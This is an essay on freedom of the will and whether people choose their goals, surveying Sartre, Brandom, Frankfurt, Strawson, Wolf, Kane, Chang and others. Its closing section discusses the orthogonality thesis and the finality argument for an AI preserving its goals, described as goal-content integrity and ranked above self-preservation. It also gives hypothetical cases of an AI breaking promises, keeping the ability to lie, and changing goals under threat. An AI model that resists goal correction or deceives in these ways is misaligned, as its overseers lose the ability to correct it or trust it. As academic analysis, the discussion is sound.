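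Sartre says Kant's ethics fails here too. If the student stays, he risks treating the people who fight on his behalf as means, and if he goes, he risks treating his mother as a means. But Kant prohibited only treating people *merely* as means, a word Sartre leaves out when he states the rule. Looking after one's mother doesn't exploit soldiers the way a false promise exploits a lender. Kant would probably say that both options come under the duty to promote other people's happiness, which allows some latitude. He also mentions that love of one's parents may limit the general love of one's neighbour. This clears Kant of contradiction, but Sartre is right that Kant's ethics doesn't tell the student what to do.

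### The fundamental project

Most choices have clearer reasons behind them than the student's. Someone joins a political party because she cares about the poor, or gives up a job because it bores her. Sartre says that conscious decisions such as joining a party, writing a book or getting married usually express "a prior and more spontaneous decision". In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he had called this earlier choice a person's fundamental project. His example is a hiker who gets tired and throws down his pack while his companions, who are just as tired, walk on. The hiker treats tiredness as something to give in to, while his companions treat it as part of the pleasure of the walk. He could have kept going, but only by changing his whole way of relating to his body and the world.

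Like an ultimate goal, a fundamental project explains why some things matter to a person and others don't. Her everyday reasons depend on it, so she can't have adopted it for those reasons. In Sartre's view she can still abandon it at any time, since her past choices don't bind her.

Critics accused Sartre of reducing morality to whim. He replied that a person always chooses in a situation she can't avoid, and compared her to a painter. Nobody can say beforehand what a painter ought to paint, and he can't derive it from rules, but we don't call his work irresponsible. The values appear in how well the parts of the finished picture fit together. This describes well how people sometimes discover what they want, and it resembles Simon's remarks about oil painting. But a painter also scrapes off paint that looks wrong to him. If it looked wrong only because he had chosen that it should, he could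 choose otherwise and leave the paint on.

Sartre also says that a person who chooses for herself chooses for everyone. In his examples, a man who marries commits humanity to monogamy, and a worker who joins a Christian trade union out of resignation wills resignation for all. This sounds like Kant, but Kant asks whether everyone could follow a policy to find out whether it is permissible, while Sartre thinks that choosing something already affirms its value for all. It is hard to see why, since a man can marry without thinking his unmarried friends have made a mistake.

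Freedom seems to be one value that people do not invent. Sartre argues that people who understand that values depend on them can only want freedom, their own and other people's, as the foundation of all values. He can therefore criticise people who hide from their freedom by blaming their passions or their upbringing. But this standard permits opposite choices, so the student could either go or stay. Sartre makes a similar comparison between two heroines of nineteenth-century novels. Maggie Tulliver gives up the man she loves for the sake of another woman, while La Sanseverina, in Sartre's view, would have sacrificed the other woman for her passion. He considers their moralities equivalent because both women ultimately aim at freedom.

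### Brandom on sapience

The American philosopher Robert Brandom agrees with Kant that freedom is a kind of constraint, but he thinks the constraints come from social practices. In "Freedom and Constraint by Norms" (1979), he contrasts being subject to causes with being subject to norms, standards that make an action correct or incorrect. *Normative Binding* explains his reading of Kant by comparing people with planets. On this reading, a planet moves in accordance with the laws of mechanics without following them, while people follow rules because they have some conception of what the rules are. They remain autonomous as long as they make the rules for themselves. Graves, writing in the journal *Existenz*, finds much the same idea in Korsgaard, who also starts from Kant: someone becomes more than a heap of impulses by making herself responsible to principles she imposes on herself.

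Brandom uses the word "sapience" for the ability that makes this possible. A parrot that learns to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red is sentient, because it can sense the difference between red and green. But it doesn't know that a red thing must be coloured, or that something red all over can't be green. A child who understands the word knows what else she commits herself to by using it, and what would count as a reason for or against what she says. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons.

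Getting from this game to freedom from one's drives takes several steps. A four-year-old, for example, hits her brother because he took her pencil. At first her anger simply causes the blow. When her parents ask why she did it, she answers that he took her pencil, and so offers a reason that other people can dispute. Her brother says that she lent it to him. If this is true, her reason was a bad one, however angry she felt. Once she can follow such an exchange, she can also go through it in her head before she acts and ask whether her anger is justified. She still gets angry, but she can now treat the anger as a possible reason for hitting him and reject it.

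Hume would say that reasoning alone can't stop someone from doing something. She must also want something, such as her parents' approval. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom tries to give a non-Humean account. He compares three pieces of reasoning: only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it; I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie; and repeating the gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so I shall not repeat it. A follower of Hume would add a desire to each, but Brandom thinks all three can be good as they stand. The first holds for people who want to stay dry, the second for anyone with the job, and the third for everybody. When someone says she wants to stay dry, she makes explicit that she accepts the first pattern. On this account, desire is one of several sources of reasons, so not all of a person's reasons have to come from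 something she already wanted.

Brandom also tries to explain how accepting a reason can move a person's body. People can learn to respond to red things by saying that they are red, and nobody finds this mysterious. In the same way, he thinks, they can learn to respond to a commitment to put on a tie by putting one on.

This doesn't entirely answer Hume, who could say that bank employees put on ties because their training gave them a new desire to fit in. If so, they have gained another drive, not become free of their drives. But we can test whether this motive is just a habit by seeing what an employee does when he hears that the bank has dropped its dress code. If he leaves his tie at home, his motive depends on whether the reason for wearing it still holds. Such a motive can be called a desire, but it has the flexibility that Brandom's account requires.

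### New goals and revised norms

This explains how people can resist goals they already have. Brandom also argues that the constraints of language let people form goals they couldn't have had without it. By following the rules of a language, speakers can produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before, and so believe and intend new things. An animal can want water without language, but nobody could want to eradicate smallpox without the concept of a disease, which belongs to a network of claims about infection, symptoms and cures. Similarly, a chess player who refused to obey the rules wouldn't gain any freedom, because without the rules there would be no checkmate to aim at.

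The rules can also change. When the four-year-old grows up, she may ask why taking someone's pencil should ever justify hitting him. Philosophers in this tradition follow Wilfrid Sellars, who thought people can question any claim, though not all at once. If this holds for claims about what is worth pursuing, no goal is permanently safe from criticism, not even the ones evolution or her parents gave her.

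The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani builds on this in "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014). He thinks people who commit themselves to humanity take on more than they realise, just as someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems she doesn't yet know. Working out what the commitment involves may require them to revise their whole picture of what a human being is, so they can't treat their present picture as a fixed limit. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he develops the view through a thought experiment about artificial agents. They begin with little more than the ability to sense and react, and become minds in the full sense only when they share a language and hold each other to norms. Peter Wolfendale, a British philosopher who defends a similar position, separates the rational capacities of *Homo sapiens* from the biology of the species. Both views hold that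 sapience depends on what a being can do, so it doesn't require a human body.

The tradition establishes less than its boldest statements suggest. Someone may be able to question any of her goals and still find no reason to give one up. Gibbard's imagined coherent Caligula might answer every question about his cruelty without contradicting himself. Brandom could reply that Caligula's victims also take part in giving and asking for reasons, and can refuse to accept his answers. But their refusal would move him only if he already treated their objections as reasons.

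Communities can also teach bad reasons. A nineteenth-century officer might fight a duel because his friends all agreed that an insult required it. Following their norms would help him overcome a powerful drive, the fear of death, but might also get him killed. Norms can therefore free people from their drives while leaving them under the control of their neighbours. The officer becomes freer in the sense Brandom needs only if he can also ask whether honour is worth dying for, and if somebody around him will take the question seriously.

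### Taylor's objection to radical choice

In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor criticises the idea of radical choice, a choice of basic values made without relying on any values the person already accepts. He first distinguishes two ways to evaluate desires. In weak evaluation, a person only asks which option she feels like more, as when choosing between two cakes. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves, for example by deciding that her wish for revenge is petty and that she would be a worse person if she acted on it, even if she enjoyed it.

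Sartre wants basic choices to be serious in the second way. Taylor uses the example of Sartre's student to argue that radical choice can't make them so. The young man is in agony because his mother and his country both have a real claim on him, whatever he decides. If his choice had created the claims, he could end his dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer counted. He could also make whether to buy an ice cream a terrible dilemma, and then decide that it wasn't one.

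A person who set aside every standard would have only the strength of her attraction to each option to go on, so she would be choosing a way of life as she chooses a cake. If she ignored her feelings as well, she would just pick one, as someone picks one of two identical tins from a shelf. Taylor doubts that we should call this a choice between values.

Sartre might reply that the student had already chosen to be a loving son and a patriot, and that these earlier choices gave the claims their weight. This makes the dilemma easier to understand, but the same problem arises for his fundamental project, which he chose by no standard. And since Sartre thinks the student can abandon that project whenever he likes, the student could still escape his dilemma by becoming a different kind of person. Appealing to freedom as the foundation of all values doesn't help either, because it permits both answers.

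Taylor's objection therefore refutes the claim that all of a person's values come from her own choice, but not Sartre's observation that no rule ranks the student's two options. Taylor accepts that people face such dilemmas. Someone can recognise two claims on her that she didn't invent and still have to decide between them without a common scale, like the agent with no exchange rate between her goals.

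Kant can answer the objection because his autonomous agent always has a standard, the moral law, which the agent didn't choose. The objection applies to his view only where the law permits more than one option. If a student must choose between medicine and engineering, and both are permissible, the law doesn't favour either. She could reasonably follow her inclinations, but her choice would then be closer to weak evaluation than to giving herself a law. Kant still avoids the objection because he doesn't think freedom consists in choosing an occupation.

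Brandom can answer that people always judge a goal by other norms they already accept. The girl with the pencil rejects her anger because she accepts that people may keep what they have borrowed until they have to return it. This is close to Taylor's own view. He thinks people are responsible for their deepest values because they can try to describe them better, and can notice when a description is shallow or self-serving. The standard for a good description is often vague, but people are still trying to get the description right.

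The reply is weaker when Negarestani allows reason to revise everything about what human beings are and want. If a community replaced all its norms at once, it would have nothing by which to judge the new ones, and its members would be in the position of Taylor's radical chooser. Sellars's restriction rules this out, but a community could still replace all its norms over several generations, just as someone with ten ends who replaces one a year may have none of the originals left after a decade.

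People can choose their own goals only to a limited extent. A child has to accept some norms from her parents and teachers before she can give a reason for anything. She can criticise those norms later, but only by using other norms that she also learned from somebody. If freedom required her to choose every standard she uses, she would need a further standard for each choice, and so on without end. Galen Strawson uses this regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

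## The view that freedom does not require choosing one's goals

Strawson's regress is a problem only if freedom requires people to choose their goals, and a much older account of freedom doesn't require this. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that a free man is one who meets no obstacle to doing what he has a will to do. A river is free in the same sense when no dam holds it back. Hobbes applied the word "free" to the man, not to his will. Hume agreed in 1748 that liberty is the power to act or not to act as one's will determines, and thought everyone has it except prisoners in chains. By this standard the contented heir is free, even though he has never asked whether his pleasures are worth having.

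One writer on an online forum used a similar idea to argue against a proposal to build a free AI. The writer argued that it makes sense to ask whether Sally is free because she already has ultimate values, such as eating good food with friends. She is free if she can pursue them without interference from other people. An AI would also need values before anyone could ask whether it was free, and it would get them from its builders, even if they thought they were leaving the choice to the AI.

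The writer is right that nobody can interfere with an agent that wants nothing, but an agent's wants needn't be ultimate or complete for someone to interfere with them. If a father stops a toddler from taking a biscuit, we can see that he has stopped her from doing what she wants, even if we don't know what she wants for its own sake. Thornley's agent with a preferential gap seems to be a counterexample to the writer's claim that a mind without a utility function is a logical contradiction. Even if Sally needs some values before she can be free, she might be free to revise them later.

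The classical account has more trouble explaining why addicts seem unfree. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that anyone who does something intentionally was able to do it, so the account seems to make every intentional action free. A kleptomaniac steals intentionally, and nobody holds him back, yet he doesn't seem free. Defenders of the classical view therefore need to explain how a person's own mind can limit her freedom. But if Strawson's argument is correct, they can't make freedom depend on her having created her own mind.

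### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, is concerned with "true" moral responsibility. If people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that punishing some of them in hell and rewarding others in heaven could be just. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she values.
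2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She can make such a choice only if she already has some principles to choose by, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. So she must be truly responsible for those principles too, which means she must have chosen them by still earlier principles.
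6. The same applies to the earlier principles, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose a banker decides after a month in hospital that helping people matters more than money, and becomes a nurse. Her stay affected her deeply because her mother had taught her to notice other people's suffering. If we trace the causes back far enough, we reach her genes and early childhood, which she didn't choose. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on how they already are. If a random event in the banker's brain had made the difference, her choice would have been a matter of luck, and she still wouldn't be responsible for it.

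We can adapt the argument to goals. Suppose a person is free only if she has chosen all her goals. Since her life had a beginning, there must have been a first time she chose one. If she was guided by a goal she already had, she hadn't chosen that goal, so she isn't free. If nothing guided her, her choice was arbitrary, like that of Taylor's radical chooser. So freedom in this sense is either impossible or not worth having.

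Strawson reports that his argument has convinced nearly all the students he has discussed it with, and that only two, both religious, rejected it in fifteen years. But he thinks accepting it makes little difference to how choices feel. His example is someone on the steps of a shop who has just enough money for a cake and sees a person collecting for Oxfam. Even if she accepts the argument, it will seem completely clear to her that the choice is up to her. In the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says that he can't really live with his conclusion from day to day either.

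Critics usually attack step 2. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand that people create themselves. For example, we blame a cruel landlord without first asking how he became cruel, but we may hesitate when we hear about his childhood. If common sense is divided, Strawson can't simply appeal to it to support step 2. Many philosophers go further and say that what matters is how a person relates to her desires now.

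### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. This is a second-order desire, but the doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt thinks such volitions are essential to being a person.

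He then compares three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is for the desire to refrain to determine what he does. He can therefore say without contradiction that the force making him take the drug isn't his own, even though the craving is his in another sense.

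The second addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire wins. He can still reason, and may be very clever at getting hold of the drug. Frankfurt thinks all young children and all nonhuman animals are wantons.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would try to revive it. His will isn't free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether he wanted it to or not. But Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

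On Frankfurt's account, people have freedom of action when they can do what they want to do, and freedom of the will when they can have the will they want to have. He thinks someone who has both has all the freedom we can conceive of. She needn't have chosen her first-order desires, and it doesn't matter whether earlier causes or pure chance brought her desires into harmony. The theory therefore denies that a free person has to go back to the beginning of Strawson's regress, though it doesn't stop the regress itself.

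### Watson's objection

Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so Watson asks why they should have special authority. A second-order volition that opposes a craving adds another desire to the conflict, but it doesn't show which desire is truly the person's own. She could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. To adapt one of Watson's examples, suppose a woman wants to leave her husband but wishes this desire would not move her. She has that wish only because her parents taught her that divorce is wicked, which she no longer believes. The wish seems less her own than her desire to leave.

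Moving up to a third-order desire raises the same problem. Frankfurt anticipated this, saying that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there are no further questions to ask. Watson replies that if this just means she refuses to go any higher, it is arbitrary, and if the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, the higher orders don't explain that authority. He adds that people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. They ask what is worth doing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on.

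Frankfurt answered in the 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness" with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check her answer, then check the check, and so on without end. Stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting on a desire when she is wholehearted about it, meaning that she has no conflict over it and doesn't expect more reflection to produce one.

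This is a reasonable answer to the charge that she stops arbitrarily, but it also accepts much of Watson's objection, since the desire now gets its authority from the absence of conflict rather than from a higher-order desire. The comparison is also incomplete, because a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident about it, and a wholehearted person has nothing similar to check her desire against. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) makes accepting a desire easier still. Acceptance is usually the default condition, and a person can accept a desire with weary resignation as well as with approval.

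Watson's own solution is to distinguish what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing it. A person's values are roughly the principles and ends that, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, she would defend as making up a good life. She acts freely when her values determine what she does. The kleptomaniac isn't free, because his desire to steal operates independently of his values.

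Like Taylor, Watson thinks that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values. But this doesn't explain why the values she judges from should count as hers if she simply absorbed them from other people. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson criticises Frankfurt for neglecting where second-order attitudes come from, and admits in a footnote that the same criticism applies to his own essay.

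### What people cannot help caring about

In his later work, Frankfurt put more weight on what people care about. Someone who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and Frankfurt says that she will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. Caring therefore gives her goals some continuity over time. By contrast, she wouldn't mind losing an idle wish, such as a wish to flick away a crumb.

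A person may not be able to choose what she cares about. Frankfurt argues that love is involuntary. He says that children seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them, not the other way around. A person can sometimes make love more or less likely, for example by spending more time with someone or keeping away, but she can't start or stop loving merely by deciding to.

Frankfurt calls the limits this puts on the will "volitional necessity". One of his examples is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't go through with it. Another, recounted in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther knew that in one sense he was able to do what he said he couldn't. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Frankfurt says that such actions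 are wholly voluntary even though the person has no real alternative.

For Frankfurt, Luther is freer than the unwilling addict, even though neither has a real alternative, because the addict wishes he could resist his craving, while Luther doesn't wish he could recant. If Luther became able to recant, he would probably think he had lost something. Frankfurt therefore considers volitional necessity compatible with freedom, since people don't want to overcome it.

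Frankfurt also makes the stronger claim that freedom depends on such limits. Suppose a woman could stop caring about anything by deciding to, and is deciding whether to keep loving her daughter. Any reason she finds will depend on something else she cares about, and she could stop caring about that too. Eventually she would have no basis for a decision. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* reports Frankfurt's conclusion that without personal limits our decisions would be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous, but rejects it and defends a freer way of forming cares.

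Frankfurt's argument shows that she needs some fixed points whenever she makes a decision, but not that any of them must be permanent. She could rely on her love for her daughter when she decides about her career, and on other cares if she ever had to reconsider her relationship with her daughter.

Frankfurt uses a regress to argue that nothing is important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so we would already need to know which differences are important. He thinks the regress stops at the fact of what a person does care about, which she has to know before she can ask what she should care about. Strawson's regress has much the same form, but Strawson concludes from it that nobody is ultimately responsible, whereas Frankfurt concludes that we were wrong to look for a justification that starts from nothing.

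Frankfurt still considers some goals more sensible than others. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no contradiction, but says that we would call anyone who had it crazy, and mean it literally. Nearly everyone cares about staying alive and healthy, having some contact with other people, and avoiding endless pain or boredom. In Frankfurt's view, a person who wanted the opposite for its own sake would have a deformed will, but would not have made a mistake that anybody could point out.

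People also need some ultimate goals to have anything worth doing. Frankfurt thinks someone who wanted everything only as a means to something else could stay busy but would get no real sense of achievement. Aristotle holds that means get their point from the ends they serve. In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), Frankfurt had already argued that ends are also useful, because without them no activity would have a purpose and life would be empty. So we can judge an ultimate goal partly by the activity involved in pursuing it. A man who grows leeks for the village show may win only a small cup, but growing them gives him months of planning and digging.

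The prize leek is not a mere means to an interesting life, though it may seem so, because the man gets that life only if he really wants to grow a fine leek. If he didn't care how the leeks turned out, there would be little point in planning or arguing. So he has a reason to acquire an ultimate goal, but if caring is involuntary, he can't acquire it just because he has that reason. He can, however, rent an allotment and see whether he comes to care.

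### Wolf on good reasons

Frankfurt and Watson both allow that a person can be free even when what she cares about is worthless or cruel. Susan Wolf objects, and her best-known example is a dictator's son who fully endorses the brutal values he grew up with. Wolf argues in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that freedom is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On this view, a free person must be able to act on her values, and also to develop and change them on the basis of the right information and by the right means.

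She also rejects the idea that a free agent must be able to choose on no basis at all. *Freedom Within Reason [Book Review]* explains that such an agent would be no more bound by reason than by desire. Wolf thinks no responsible person would want the ability to act against reason. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning in a pond and jumps in, and her nature made it impossible for her to walk away. The ability to walk away would have been no use to her. She saw what mattered and responded to it, so on Wolf's view she was free and deserves praise.

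Suppose a man walks past the pond because his upbringing has left him unable to see any reason to help. He couldn't have done otherwise either, but Wolf would say that he isn't free, because he can't respond to the reasons there are. On her view, someone who couldn't have done otherwise was still free if what stopped her was a good understanding of the situation.

Wolf doesn't think that people need to have chosen the upbringing that gave them their abilities in order to be free. She considers the wish to form our own desires from nothing both futile and arbitrary. Some of the forces outside our control help us to see the world as it is, and she thinks these support our freedom. Similarly, nobody thinks that people with good eyesight are less free because they didn't choose it.

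Wolf, like Frankfurt, makes freedom less demanding without solving the regress. Strawson could accept everything she says about the two people at the pond and still deny that the woman ultimately deserves a reward, since she was lucky to become someone who would jump in. Wolf's account also needs right reasons that don't simply depend on what a person happens to care about, and Frankfurt denies that there are any. Good reasons also often don't single out one option. For someone in the position of Sartre's student, Wolf's freedom consists in understanding the reasons on both sides, even if that doesn't settle which to act on.

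### Choosing some of one's goals

Other philosophers think that freedom requires some choice of goals, even if nobody can choose all of them. Robert Kane thinks people make this choice when their motives conflict. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting. Kane thinks that she tries to do both, and that the physical processes in her brain do not determine which effort will succeed. He calls the resulting choice a self-forming action, because it helps to make her the kind of person who stops or the kind who doesn't. If she later helps people without any struggle, she can be responsible for that too, because her earlier choices made it easy.

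Strawson answers that Kane has only added luck. The woman's existing character shaped both efforts, and if chance decided between them, she can't take credit for the result. Peter van Inwagen illustrates the worry with a thought experiment. Suppose we could rewind the world to the moment before her choice 1,000 times, and she stopped to help in 600 of the replays and went to her meeting in the other 400. She was exactly the same before the choice in every replay, so nothing about her explains why she actually stopped to help rather than going to her meeting.

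Kane replies that whichever effort succeeds, the woman has done something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. He compares her to an angry man who brings his fist down on a glass table. It may be undetermined whether the glass will break, but if it does, he can hardly say that chance broke it. The reply shows that a person can be responsible for something that might not have happened. But unlike the man, the woman was trying to do two incompatible things, and the comparison doesn't explain why she succeeded at one rather than the other.

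Kane is the only one of these philosophers who claims to stop the regress. If he is right about the brain, it stops in one respect, because the woman's earlier character doesn't fully explain her choice. But she already had both goals before she reached the alley, and she hadn't chosen either. Her choice settled which one she would act on, and perhaps which would matter more to her in future. Strawson adds that nobody could ever know whether people have this kind of freedom, since he thinks nobody can show that determinism is false.

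Ruth Chang thinks people can choose what to pursue when their existing reasons don't settle the matter. Suppose a student can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher, and a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle it. She has a preferential gap, like the woman with the egg and the album, and Chang would say that the two careers are "on a par". Chang thinks the student can then commit herself to one of them, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. Similarly, people who commit themselves to a partner gain reasons to make sacrifices for that person that they don't have for somebody equally kind and funny.

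Chang's view resembles Sartre's, except that she allows people to create reasons only when the reasons they already have don't settle the matter. The student can't give herself a reason to become a torturer by committing herself to torture. Taylor's objection has less force against this view, because most of the student's standards stay in place while she chooses. But if she created a reason just by committing herself, it isn't obvious why she couldn't abandon it as easily on a bad day. For Chang's view to work, commitments must be harder to undo than to make, or undoing them must at least take more than a passing change of mood.

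Chang's account doesn't stop the regress. The student didn't choose the reasons that made law and philosophy attractive, and no further reason explains why she committed herself to one of them. Strawson would say that her commitment came either from how she already was or from chance. But Chang requires less than Strawson does. On her view, people help to make themselves who they are by settling questions that their reasons leave open, so their goals are partly up to them.

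Chang's student knows roughly what she would be choosing, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) considers people who want to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. For example, someone taking a classical music course to learn to love the music may fall asleep at concerts and go only because a friend is going. She has some sense that the music is worth loving, but knows that she poorly understands its value. Callard thinks she acts on a special kind of reason, directed toward a value she will understand properly only if she succeeds.

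Callard uses this to answer a dilemma much like Hume's, in which the woman's new love of music either follows from her old values or is arbitrary. Callard answers that the standard comes from the person the woman is trying to become. Similarly, someone learning Portuguese corrects her accent to match speakers she can't yet imitate, not how she talked last year. This also helps distinguish the music student from Millgram's addict, whose desire grows without any effort to understand what is good about the drug, while she keeps trying to hear what she has been missing.

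This is a better explanation than Kane's or Chang's of how someone can rationally acquire a goal that her earlier goals didn't justify. But it only weakens what freedom requires. Although the woman's future love of music can set the standard for her efforts, it can't have caused her to sign up for the course. Perhaps a teacher once played her a record, or she envied a friend who cried at the opera. She didn't choose to find these experiences interesting, and her patience may have come from her parents. If she is responsible for her love of music, it is because she worked for years to acquire it, not because she chose everything that made her begin.

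## Whether an AI system would keep the goals it was given

Callard's music student hopes to end up caring about something new, but many writers on AI expect an advanced AI to protect the ultimate goal it started with. To predict this of a real system, such as one told to produce paper clips, they need three claims: that a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal, that an agent with a fixed goal would try to keep it, and that the methods people use to build AI produce agents with fixed goals. Support for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, a proof that such agents are possible wouldn't show that anybody will build one.

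### Whether intelligence limits goals

Bostrom supports the claim about possibility with the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use these skills for any goal. He infers that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any ultimate goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. For example, an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was.

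Bostrom argues that even if some goals are wrong, a very intelligent agent might not discover this. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, an AI could be a brilliant planner without the ability to grasp them. This argument works because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. It leaves open whether an agent that understood everything people understand could be indifferent to morality.

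Armstrong tries to show how someone could build a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal. If the design has a separate utility function, the builder can replace it with another. For other designs, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of various actions. The builder connects it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paper clips. This AI queries the oracle about each of its options and takes the one that would lead to the most clips, so the pair acts as a superintelligent clip-maker. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

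This is a strong argument that such agents are possible, but it gives little evidence about how they would develop. Armstrong says his thesis is about which agents can exist, not how an agent's goals change over time. Bostrom also cautions that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent the goal one wants.

### The finality argument

The claim that an agent would protect its goal rests on what Totschnig calls the finality argument. Yudkowsky gave a version in 2001, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave another in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

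1. A rational agent has a well-defined ultimate goal.
2. It judges every possible action by the goal it has now, and changing its goal is one possible action.
3. If it changed its goal, its future self would do less to achieve the present one.
4. So the agent judges the change to be worse than no change, and doesn't make it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that more people would die if he took it. A paper-clip maker that considered switching to drawing pins would reason in the same way. It would compare how many clips it expected to make in each case, rather than the value of clips and pins, and would reject the switch because it would lead to fewer clips.

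Bostrom calls the resulting tendency "goal-content integrity". It applies only to ultimate goals, since an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal that no longer helps. He considers it more basic than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy keeps pursuing the same goal. But if every copy survived with a new goal, none would pursue the old one.

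Totschnig also gives a shorter version of the argument, which is that only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing an ultimate goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher. But the present goal could itself justify a replacement, so the argument doesn't prove that the agent will never change its goal. The longer version depends on the prediction in step 3, which is sometimes false.

### When a new goal serves the old one

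Bostrom himself describes four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its ultimate goal. Storing part of the goal may use more resources than that part is worth. The agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or annoy them. The agent may also want others to trust it.

The last possibility is the main subject of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). In one of its examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. To add some numbers, suppose her help raises the AI's utility by 10 and giving the reward lowers it by 3. Once she has helped, the AI does better by breaking its promise (10) than by keeping it (7). Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI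 visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. Breaking the promise would then leave it with only 5, so the AI would keep its promise. Alice therefore helps, and the AI ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues think that most such changes need three conditions. The AI must expect the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change.

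An AI also wouldn't necessarily make itself honest. Miller and colleagues imagine one that has to defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if he can't tell which it is. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong when it is. Its silence would therefore reveal that the castle is weak, so it would lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from it and always raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 30 when the fields are raided. It then loses 50 on average if it can't lie and 30 if it can.

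A threat can also lead an AI to change its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paper-clip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every clip it comes across. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ clips. The clip-maker works out which answer leads to more clips, and agrees. (Häggström notes that an AI following functional decision theory, whose authors meant it partly to protect agents from blackmail, would apparently refuse.)

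An AI can make a series of changes to its goals that each look sensible at the time but end very badly by its original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paper-clip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and, to win each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to clips and tacks. They then meet a third AI, which loves tacks and hates clips, and which threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 10 clips and 10 tacks, while giving in would mean 30 tacks and no clips. By their shared function, war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 15, so they give in, and the original clip-maker now wants to rid the universe of clips.

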